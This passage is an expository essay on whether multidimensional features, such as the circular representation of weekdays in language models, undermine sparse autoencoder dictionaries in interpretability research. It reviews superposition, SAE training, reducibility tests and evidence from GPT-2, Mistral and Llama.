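# Do multidimensional features undermine sparse dictionaries, or only complicate them?

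## Sparse dictionaries, directions and multidimensional features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts people can understand. The SAE learns a dictionary, which is a long list of directions, only a few of which are active at any moment. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what variables a trained network computes and how it combines them. Researchers who use SAEs usually assume, often without stating it, that one direction represents one concept. Some concepts don't fit this assumption well. For example, several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two directions to describe.

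### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's working state for that token is a list of numbers called an activation vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test bed, the list has 768 entries, so it is a point in a space with 768 axes. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neurons' outputs also form an activation vector.

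Interpreting such a vector one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Similarly, a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

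The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the model itself represents: that the text is in Korean, say, or that a bracket is still open. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, suppose that each feature i has its own direction wᵢ in activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum of the active ones, each scaled by its strength sᵢ:

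x = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + s₃w₃ + …

This is the linear representation hypothesis in its strong form. (A weaker form keeps the sum but lets a single feature occupy more than one direction.)

A space with 768 axes has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but if the directions may overlap a little, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of axes. The overlap causes interference: a later layer that measures feature i by projecting x onto wᵢ gets sᵢ plus a small contribution from every other active feature. When features are rare, few are active together, so the errors stay small, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove much of the remaining error.

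Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the networks represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. The networks stored more features when they were sparse, in directions that were not all at right angles. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

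When a model has more features than neurons, some neurons must serve several features. But removing superposition would not make neurons readable, and Bricken and colleagues give a small example. A model uses a single neuron, which can only be on or off, to predict the next token. Four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each has its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can assign all its probability to the correct token in a quarter of cases, but must split it evenly among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The ambiguous neuron gives better predictions, so training on text will tend to produce it. Finding readable units therefore requires looking for directions other than the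 neurons' own axes.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is meant to undo superposition by writing each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. The list needs more directions than the vector has dimensions, since there are supposedly more features than dimensions. Infinitely many weighted sums then give the same vector. Requiring sparsity makes the problem solvable, because very few of those sums use only a handful of directions.

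The network has two layers. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the first layer, the encoder, computes a strength for each of its n units:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Training sets the vector eᵢ and the number aᵢ. Each unit is a latent. The second layer, the decoder, has one direction dᵢ for each latent and adds up their contributions, plus a constant offset b, to give a reconstruction of x:

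x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Many papers also call these units features. Calling them latents distinguishes them from the model's own features, which an SAE may not have found.

Training minimises the average, over a great many activation vectors, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + … + zₙ‖dₙ‖)

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction, so minimizing it favors accuracy. The second term is a penalty that favors sparsity. Each active latent adds to the penalty in proportion to the size of its contribution, so a latent that doesn't improve accuracy enough to offset its penalty ends up at zero. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink every zᵢ and stretch every dᵢ to match, which would make the penalty almost zero without changing the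 reconstruction. Some other designs drop the penalty and cap the number of latents that may be active at once.

These dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents for their 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65 percent of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

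The loss doesn't measure whether latents are meaningful or how the model later uses the vector. Templeton and colleagues use it as a proxy for interpretability because, in their experience, dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but this isn't guaranteed. The architecture does guarantee that each latent has a single direction. Since zᵢ is never negative, a latent can only move the reconstruction along a ray in that direction. An SAE will therefore represent any activation in terms of rays, whether or not the model's own features are rays.

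Two methods related to the SAE matter for circuit tracing, the study of how features at one point in a network produce features at another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders that predict an MLP block's output from its input, so their latents approximate the block's computation and not just its state. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders, which jointly encode and reconstruct the activations of several layers or of two models, so one latent can represent a feature that persists across layers. Like an SAE, a transcoder has a single decoder direction per latent, while a crosscoder has one per latent for each layer.

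### A feature that needs a plane

Place the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, with Monday at angle zero, Tuesday a seventh of a turn further on, and so forth. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found roughly this arrangement in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, an open model. If Monday is day 0, day number m has the coordinates

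(cos(2πm/7), sin(2πm/7))

Monday is then at (1.00, 0.00), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. The second differs for every day, but sorting by it gives Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday, which is not a meaningful order. Rotating the axes by any angle gives two new coordinates that work equally well but are no more meaningful individually. The meaning is in the angle, because moving forward one day, including from Sunday to Monday, is always a rotation by a seventh of a turn, which acts on both coordinates together.

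Any two unrelated features also span a plane, though, so something that needs two coordinates is not necessarily a multidimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore define when a candidate is reducible, based on how its values are distributed over all the inputs on which it is active. The feature is reducible if its coordinates can be rotated and shifted so that they split into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions.

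One condition is that the distribution is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

The authors suggest latitude and longitude as an example from natural language. Both are present whenever a text names a place, but if knowing one gives no information about the other, they are two separate features.

The other condition is that the distribution is a mixture, a sum of two distributions that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions:

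p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

Here δ(b) means b is fixed at zero. In a share w of the cases only a varies, and the remaining cases lie elsewhere. Dog breeds might behave like this. If each breed has its own direction and a token names one breed at a time, the directions are never active together, and the apparent many-dimensional "breed" feature is a set of one-dimensional features. A feature is irreducible if no combination of rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. An irreducible feature with two or more coordinates is a multidimensional feature in the strict sense.

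The circle of days is clearly not separable. For seven equally common points, the two coordinates share at least 1.95 of the 2.81 bits needed to identify a day, however the axes are rotated. The mixture condition is more awkward, because seven exact points strictly count as a mixture. A line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the probability, and the other five points lie off it.

Real activations never meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, so zero means that some rotation makes them fully independent. They estimate it for a two-dimensional feature by trying 1,000 angles. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside some thin, straight band across the plane. A high share suggests that a simpler feature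 lies within the supposed multidimensional one. On synthetic data, the band contained 64 percent of the points for a feature they judged likely to be a mixture and 18 percent for one they judged unlikely to be.

So irreducibility comes in degrees, and Engels and colleagues concede that the degree may be subjective. It also depends on the text, because p is a distribution over inputs. In a corpus where latitude predicted longitude, the pair would stop being separable without any change in the model. The test is also purely statistical, so a feature can pass it even if the model never uses the plane as a unit. Engels and colleagues drafted an alternative definition based on interventions, which tests whether one can split a subspace into parts without changing the model's answers on a task. They did not make it their main definition because it needs a chosen set of prompts, which rules out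 an open-ended search.

### Width, subspace and curve

This literature uses "dimension" for three different numbers. The width of the activation space is the length of the activation vector, which is 768 in GPT-2 small and the same for every feature. The embedding dimension of a feature is the dimension of the subspace it occupies, or the number of directions needed to span all its values. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a value on the feature's curve or surface. The circle of days has an embedding dimension of two and an intrinsic dimension of one, since an angle is enough to locate a point on it. It is still a multidimensional feature because that term refers to the embedding dimension.

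Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model the activation vector, of width d, as a sum of points on a few curves or surfaces from a large set. Each curve or surface i has dᵢ intrinsic coordinates and lies in a subspace of dimension kᵢ. The strong linear representation hypothesis is the special case where all of them are rays. In this model, superposition means that the kᵢ add up to more than d, so a feature that spans a plane adds twice as much to the total as one that spans a line. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, instead use dᵢ for the dimension of the subspace.

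The days of the week in GPT-2 show why a feature's dimensions need to be counted carefully. In the data of Engels and colleagues, the days form a ring that widens along the direction of greatest variation, which measures intensity, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

| Feature in GPT-2 small | Width | Embedding dimension | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, varying in strength | 768 | 1 | 1 |
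| Circle of days, fixed intensity | 768 | 2 | 1 |
| Circle of days, varying intensity (a cone) | 768 | 3 | 2 |

The embedding dimension may also be higher than a plot suggests. In Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suspects that models bend such curves into extra directions to keep neighbouring values distinguishable. In that case, whatever a two-dimensional plot of the circle leaves out is part of the feature, not noise.

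The curve or surface is called a feature manifold. Strictly speaking, a manifold is continuous, so seven separate points for the days of the week don't qualify. Olah suggests that if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a continuous representation. Engels and colleagues saw something similar in Mistral 7B, where the phrase "very late" moves a weekday towards the next one along the circle. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that whether real activations satisfy the mathematical definition is still an open problem, and they use the word "manifold" partly out of convention.

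Each SAE latent has one direction, but a feature such as the day of the week occupies several. The question is whether grouping the right latents can recover such features, or whether a single direction is the wrong basic unit.

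## What the two sides claim and which assumption is in dispute

"One feature, one direction" bundles together at least five assumptions:

- Features are one-dimensional. Each has a single direction, and a single number gives its value.
- Features combine by addition. The activation vector for Arabic text about a Tuesday is the vector for Arabic text plus the vector for Tuesday.
- Intensity is scaling. A stronger instance of a feature is the same vector made longer, with the same meaning.
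- Few features are active at once.
- The dictionary's units are the model's units. Each latent in a good SAE stands for something the model itself uses as a variable.

The circle of weekdays contradicts the assumption that features are one-dimensional, but not the other assumptions. Much of the dispute is about how much that matters, and some of it is about what terms mean. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have not agreed on what the linear representation hypothesis states. Some use it to mean that features are one-dimensional, and others that features can be added and scaled. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, encode all features as "linear, universal, scalable, disentangled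 directions". That is probably right, but a claim with so many parts is false if any one part is false.

### Olah's case for addition and scaling

In Anthropic's research notes of July 2024, Chris Olah replied to the findings of Engels and colleagues. He concedes that *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-wrote, combined two claims in its definition, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thinks the second claim is much deeper, and he now reserves the term "linear representation" for it. By this definition, a representation is linear if the vector for several features together is the sum of their separate vectors, and if making a feature more intense multiplies its vector by a number.

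Neither condition limits a feature to one direction. The sum that expresses the strong linear representation hypothesis needs only a small change:

x = s₁v₁(θ₁) + s₂v₂(θ₂) + s₃v₃(θ₃) + …

Here θᵢ is the value of feature i (for example, which day it is), vᵢ(θᵢ) is the point on the feature's manifold for that value, and sᵢ is the intensity. For a one-dimensional feature, vᵢ is always the same vector.

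Scaling restricts the shape of the manifold. If the value stays at Tuesday while the intensity rises from zero, the vector traces out a ray from the origin. Every other day has its own ray, so different values must lie at different angles. On the circle, Tuesday at double intensity is (1.25, 1.56), which still represents Tuesday because the angle hasn't changed. Temperatures therefore can't be arranged along a single ray, because moving outwards would change the temperature instead of its intensity.

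Olah puts addition and scaling first because of what they allow a researcher to do with a model's weights. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and

W(s₁v₁ + s₂v₂) = s₁Wv₁ + s₂Wv₂

A researcher can therefore work out once what the matrix does to the Tuesday vector, and the answer holds at every intensity and alongside any other feature, at least until the next nonlinear step. If features didn't add, there would be no fixed Tuesday vector to multiply, and Olah writes that it would be "back to the drawing board". Elhage and colleagues had given a related reason to expect linearity, which is that a neuron can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step, but not a nonlinearly represented one. This argument assumes that networks represent features efficiently, which they may not always do.

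According to Olah, multidimensional features would be far less disruptive, because most interpretability work could adapt to them with little change and some of it might even get easier. Much of the evidence for linear representations comes from linear probes, which read a property by projecting the activation onto a direction, and from steering, which adds a vector to change the model's behaviour. Both usually deal with one fixed meaning at a time. A probe for Tuesday needs only Tuesday's ray, so it works whether or not that ray is part of a circle.

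### Privileged directions and hidden embeddings

Olah attaches two doubts to this argument, and both bear directly on SAEs.

He notes that the definition doesn't privilege any of a manifold's rays, and a continuous circle has infinitely many. He thinks it plausible that a handful of one-dimensional features could always serve as coordinates for the manifold, but he leaves open whether any particular handful is the natural choice. An SAE must still use a finite set of directions. It might learn the natural set if the model has one, but otherwise the directions in its dictionary partly reflect the SAE's training and not the model.

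The other doubt lies behind his suspicion that models bend curves into extra directions. Neighbouring points on a curve are nearly parallel, so projection separates them poorly. Take a neuron that projects onto Tuesday's direction. Tuesday at intensity 1 scores 1.00, and Monday scores 0.62, so a threshold between the two would separate them. But Monday at intensity 2 scores 1.25 and looks more like Tuesday than Tuesday does. A model could reduce this confusion by adding a second plane in which the days go round twice as fast:

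(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) / √2

The overlap between neighbouring days falls from 0.62 to 0.20, and Monday at intensity 2 now scores only 0.40. If the model gave the second plane somewhat less weight, a two-dimensional plot would still show a plain circle. Prieto and colleagues saw something similar in a small network, where the ring of months also rises and falls in a third direction.

Because of problems like this, Olah considered a third condition for linearity, that a linear function can read off a feature's intensity up to some noise. He left it out because he wasn't sure how to formalise it or whether it belonged in the definition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that requiring linear decoding changes how many neurons d a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active together.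 If the layer stores features as a sum but a later process may decode them by any method, d only has to grow like k log(m/k). If the decoding must also be linear, d has to grow at least like (k²/log k) log(m/k), and growth like k² log m is enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the neurons needed when any decoding method is allowed, and roughly quadruples them when decoding must be linear.

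So adding features together doesn't guarantee that the next layer can read them easily, which depends heavily on sparsity. Garg and colleagues also prove that features can have strongly correlated directions and still be linearly readable, provided the probe for each feature is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the others. Each of their features is a single number, so the theorems don't directly establish what it takes to store a curve.

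### Geometric objects as the basic unit

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, a group centred on the interpretability company Goodfire, consider the problem much more serious. Bhalla and colleagues argue that models likely compute in units that are curved structures, and that interpretability should be reorganised around recovering and manipulating them. They reason that the distance between two points on a curve of temperatures reflects how similar the temperatures are, and that a list of separate directions omits this information. A latent that responds to one stretch of the curve shows only that part, so someone who inspects the latent alone may misinterpret it or find no meaning in it.

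They also object that the SAE's training objective does not reward any coherent treatment of the curve. In their tests on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, the SAEs spread curves over many partly redundant latents. Bhalla and colleagues group latents after training, which they call the best tool available but "a workaround, not a solution". They consider grouping unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the statistics that a grouping method depends on.

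They concede, though, that if an SAE reconstructs activations well, its latents must preserve the geometry, since the decoder can rebuild the curve from them. They therefore don't take the mismatch between rays and curves as a reason to reject SAEs, but they doubt whether the latents organise the geometry in a form people can use.

The concession is weaker than it may seem. It holds only to the extent that the reconstruction is accurate, and a rare curved feature could be lost in the unexplained variance without raising the average error much. Preserving the geometry is also not enough, because the raw activation vector preserves it perfectly and is still unreadable.

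Even so, the two positions are closer than they sound. The manifold model that Bhalla and colleagues analyse keeps both addition and sparsity, though they use it as a tractable case and don't claim that real networks satisfy it. Unlike Olah's definition, it has no separate intensity, and each active feature contributes only a point on its manifold. The model therefore allows the straight row of temperatures that breaks Olah's scaling rule.

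The two sides disagree about the unit of analysis and how hard it would be to change. Olah expects existing methods to still work once researchers allow for manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues expect methods that start from single directions to keep producing fragments, so they want new methods that look for manifolds from the start. Neither side can settle this by argument, because it depends on how well grouping works.

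Finding a circle doesn't settle the dispute either, because ordinary one-dimensional features with correlated directions can also form one. Prieto and colleagues trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. Each month was a separate yes-or-no input, so the data contained twelve one-dimensional features and no month-of-the-year variable. The network still arranged the twelve directions in a ring, because January appears alongside February and December more often than alongside August, and a compressed code can exploit that. A purely linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the words occur together. If it does, co-occurrence may fully explain the shape. If the shape appears without such correlations, the network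 probably learned it for some computation.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Another line of criticism would apply even if every feature were a single ray. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) takes from Lewis Smith a distinction between a weak hypothesis, that networks encode some concepts linearly, and a strong one, that they encode all concepts that way. "Strong" here refers to how many concepts are encoded linearly, not to the number of dimensions. Combining the strong version with the assumption that a person can understand each direction in isolation gives the strong feature hypothesis, that a long enough dictionary would completely describe the model. Few researchers defend this outright, but a plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one only makes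 sense if something like it is true.

A longer dictionary isn't always a better description. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions of length one. If an SAE uses one latent for "red" and another for "square", the sparsity penalty for a red square is 2 (with λ = 1). If it uses a single latent for "red square", the penalty is only √2, about 1.41. Given enough latents, training will therefore favour the nine colour-shape combinations over the six directions the model uses. At the extreme, an SAE could reconstruct every training example by having one latent for each, but this wouldn't explain anything about how the model represents them.

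A variable can also matter to a computation without corresponding to anything in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and someone looking only at the inputs on which the counter was high would struggle to say what it meant without knowing the program. The same direction might do different jobs in different circuits, so a single label for all contexts could mislead.

The most serious doubt is whether a model must explicitly represent everything it knows. A chess program may prefer one move because it searched many moves ahead and the resulting positions were better on average. The program stores its final choice somewhere, but the reason for it is spread over the whole search. If language models do something similar, some of what they know may have no vector for an SAE to find.

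These objections challenge the assumption that the dictionary's units are the model's units. They don't favour curves over directions, because a complete catalogue of manifolds would have the same gaps. The objections matter less to a researcher who wants to find some dangerous features than to one who wants to guarantee that there are no others.

### When magnitude changes the meaning

Even where scaling holds, a feature's magnitude can't always be read as intensity. Intensity makes sense for anger, which comes in degrees, but not for a property like being Tuesday. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that for entities and all-or-nothing properties, magnitude is better understood as how strongly the input supports or highlights the property. On that reading, a longer vector still has the same meaning, as Olah's condition requires.

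Csordás and colleagues found a network in which it does. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a state vector at each step, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from a set of 30. The state vectors had between 48 and 1,024 numbers. All of the networks solved the task, the smallest with 95 percent accuracy.

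The obvious way to store such a sequence is to give each position its own subspace. To test whether networks do this, the researchers ran two sequences through a network, learned a candidate subspace of the state for each position, and swapped the contents of those subspaces between the two runs. If each subspace held the token at its position, the network would repeat the sequence with exactly the corresponding tokens exchanged. They ran a similar test for subspaces that hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. Both tests succeeded on large networks and failed almost completely on the two smallest.

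In the small networks, position turned out to be a matter of scale. The state is roughly a sum of token vectors, each multiplied by a factor that shrinks with position. With invented factors of 1 and 0.1, the sequence "a, b" is a + 0.1b, and "b, a" is b + 0.1a. The network outputs the token with the largest contribution, subtracts it, and moves on to the next largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network can reach the inner layers only by peeling off the outer ones. When they changed a token by adding the difference between the new and old token vectors, scaled for its position, most of the edits worked:

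| Share of edits that gave the intended sequence | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| One vector per token, scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The columns give the size of the state. The scaled edits also work on the large networks, which do have separate subspaces, so their success doesn't prove that a network uses the onion code. The stronger evidence is that both subspace methods fail on the small networks. Size alone doesn't explain this failure, because subspace edits succeeded on small networks trained without feeding each output back in. Compression may explain the onion code, which needs 30 directions instead of the 270 it would take to give every token its own direction in every position.

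In the onion code, features still add, but scaling a feature no longer changes only its intensity. Multiplying a's contribution by ten moves "a" from second place to first. An SAE trained on these states might well find a latent for each token. Its labels would then be correct but would omit the tokens' order, which the task requires. Neither grouping latents nor replacing directions with planes would recover that order.

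Prieto and colleagues describe a milder problem they call value-coding, where a direction carries a quantity, such as a coordinate, instead of signalling that something is present. They trained a small network to output the compass direction from one American city to another. Linear probes on its internal vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.98 for cities held out of the probes' training. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22 percent, so the network was using them.

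Doubling a city's map coordinate changes the location it represents. If a direction stores the cosine of an angle, doubling a value of 0.62 gives 1.24, which is not the cosine of any angle. Prieto and colleagues conclude that value-coding may conflict with linearity or be an exception to it. However, doubling the cosine and sine together leaves the angle unchanged, so the weekday circle satisfies Olah's definition. Map coordinates can be scaled without changing the location only if the network stores intensity in a further direction. An ordinary linear probe can still read the coordinates, so value-coding calls for a different interpretation of a latent's activity but not a new kind of mathematics.

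### When features don't add

Plain addition also has trouble with relations. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If the representation is the duck vector plus the capybara vector, the same sum also represents a capybara perched on a duck. A model that can tell them apart must do more than add the two vectors, and the paper surveys mechanisms that bind vectors together with matrices, tensors or references between tokens.

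Some of these would be compatible with Olah's definition. A model could multiply the upper animal's vector by one matrix and the lower animal's by another, and add the results. The representation would still be a sum, but "duck" would have one direction when it is on top and another when underneath, and an SAE might list them as unrelated latents. That would make a dictionary longer and harder to read without undermining it. The dictionary would be undermined if the vector for the whole scene had no separate parts for the two animals.

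### Evidence from language models

The onion result doesn't extend to language models. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs and list this as a limitation, although *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* credits them with experiments on "reduced-scale LLMs" as well as recurrent networks. They suspect that transformers could learn similar codes, because a large language model has to fit an enormous number of features into a fairly small vector. But their larger networks developed separate subspaces, and an onion only suits information that the network needs in a fixed order.

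More direct evidence comes from *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), which reports that the length of a transformer's activation vector carries information about parse depth, or how deeply a word is nested in its sentence's grammar. The paper's working hypothesis is that direction mainly determines which tokens attend to which, while length adjusts how strongly the model processes them. It limits this hypothesis to models that use standard LayerNorm, which rescales activations between steps. Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't show that any single feature changes its meaning as it grows, because the vector's length depends on all the active features together.

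Prieto and colleagues think value-coding could explain why other researchers could read city coordinates from language models by linear projection, and why some models place whole numbers on a helix. They offer this as an idea to explore and did not test it. These works therefore provide at best suggestive evidence that large language models break addition or scaling, but much stronger evidence that they break one-dimensionality. That favours treating curved features as a complication for now, but it doesn't show whether grouping latents can deal with them.

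| Finding | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Small, stable groups of latents recover most curved features without anyone specifying them in advance | Keep single directions and group them |
| Rings in language models mostly reflect which words occur together, and the models don't compute with the plane as a unit | Keep single directions |
| Groups change from one SAE to the next, or appear only when researchers already know the feature | Make geometric objects the basic unit |
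| Dictionaries of subspaces or curves explain the same behaviour more simply at a similar cost | Make geometric objects the basic unit |
| Important features of large language models change meaning with magnitude, or don't add | Neither, as both sides rely on addition and neither has a method for onion codes |
| Models do important things without representing the relevant variable anywhere | Neither, as no catalogue of features would be complete |

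## How common multidimensional features are

If only a few calendar words form circles, researchers can treat them as exceptions and keep reading latents one at a time, but that practice will mislead them almost everywhere if most features are curved. The published findings are mixed. Engels and colleagues searched roughly 2,500 clusters of latents in two models and found five clear circles, while Bhalla and colleagues, working on a third model, call manifolds "ubiquitous".

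### Five circles in two dictionaries

Engels and colleagues wanted to find multidimensional features without choosing the concepts beforehand. They expected an SAE to represent a circle with many latents that have similar directions, so they clustered the latents by the similarity of their decoder directions. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activation vectors using only that cluster's latents. They then plotted the rebuilt vectors along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which a set of points varies most.

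They divided the roughly 25,000 latents of an SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected about 500 of these by eye. Three contained clear circles: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, an SAE with 65,536 latents gave about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected roughly 2,000. Days and months appeared again, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. They saw nothing else there that was both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

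The researchers also scored all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters automatically. For each cluster, they computed the separability and mixture indices on up to four planes, averaged each index across the planes, and multiplied the separability index by one minus the mixture index. The circles for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. All three were in the top 3 percent, which is a good result for the scores, but the other 25 clusters in the top 28 were not circles the researchers had recognised. Combining the two indices in another way moved the months down to 105th, so the ranking is fairly sensitive to the formula.

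Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they didn't find more multidimensional features. They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters. Most such features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak to find them, or there may not be many.

### Whether the models use the circles

A ring can appear just because certain words occur together, so Engels and colleagues also tested whether models compute with these planes. They wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting day with steps of one to seven days and every starting month with steps of one to twelve months.

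| Correct answers | Weekdays (49 prompts) | Months (144 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

For Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* takes the activation vectors on the day or month word and fits a linear map from their top five principal components to a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, it replaces the vector's position on the circle with Thursday's and sets everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, which removes any other trace of Monday. If the plane encodes the day, the model should then answer as though the prompt had named Thursday. The paper tests 294 combinations of weekday prompt and replacement day, and 1,584 for months.

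In the early layers, changing the position on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components and leaving the rest alone. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the last token of the prompt.

The researchers measured success as the original answer's logit minus the new answer's. A logit is the score from which a model computes a token's probability. On weekdays at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average difference was −2.58 with the fitted circle and −2.01 with the plane from the SAE cluster. A difference of −2.01 makes the new answer about seven times as probable as the old one. The SAE plane also transferred better to layer 6, where it gave −2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 gave 0.03, or no net effect. Engels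 and colleagues also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, and concluded from the answers that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model uses a plane as a unit, whatever caused the ring to form. Averaging away the rest of the vector shows that the circle is sufficient for the task, but an undisturbed model may also rely on other copies of the same information. GPT-2 also has the circles but does no better than guessing at the task, so finding a circle doesn't show what a model does with it.

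### Nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues started from nine concepts. They wrote templates with one blank, such as "They are {age} years old." and "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", filled in many values, and recorded the activation vector of the last token at layer 19. For three of the concepts, they instead used existing collections of text or variations on them. Principal component plots showed smooth, often curved arrangements in which neighbouring points had similar meanings.

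| Concept | Shape reported | Number of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Days | circle | 420 |
| Years | helix | 199 |
| Colours | paraboloid | about 900 |
| Geography | hierarchical tree | about 4,000 |
| Temperature | line | 150 |
| Age | line | 99 |
| Formality | line | 1,000 |
| Sentence length | line | 5,000 |
| Political bias | one-dimensional | varies |

The researchers describe five of the nine as lines or as one-dimensional. A line can still bend through several directions, so these five may well count as multidimensional in the sense of embedding dimension. But the evidence for that comes from plots and steering, not from a reducibility test like the one Engels and colleagues ran.

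To steer the model on age, temperature, days, years and colours, Bhalla and colleagues kept enough principal components to cover 90 percent of the variance among the prompts. They divided each concept's range into five to ten bins, found the centroid (average point) of each bin, and marked evenly spaced points on the straight segments between neighbouring centroids. They then shifted the activation of a single mid-range prompt to each of these points and recorded the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order.

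The order of the outputs is more informative than their smoothness, because a network's output varies continuously with its activations and so changes smoothly along any unbroken path. For temperature, moving along one well-chosen straight direction might also take the model from "freezing" through "chilly" to "burning". Showing that the curve itself matters would require comparing a path along it with a straight line between its ends.

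### A reason to expect curves

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to think such shapes are widespread. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the dates of the year with distance measured in days. Their first hypothesis is that values and directions correspond one to one and continuously. If so, the directions must have the same topology as the values. Dates run in a cycle, so their directions must form a closed loop, though the loop may be bent.

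The second hypothesis is that nearby values have similar directions. Suppose the cosine similarity between the unit vectors v(z) and v(z′) is g(d²), where d is the distance between the values z and z′, g(0) = 1, and g falls as d grows from zero. Then for small d,

‖v(z) − v(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

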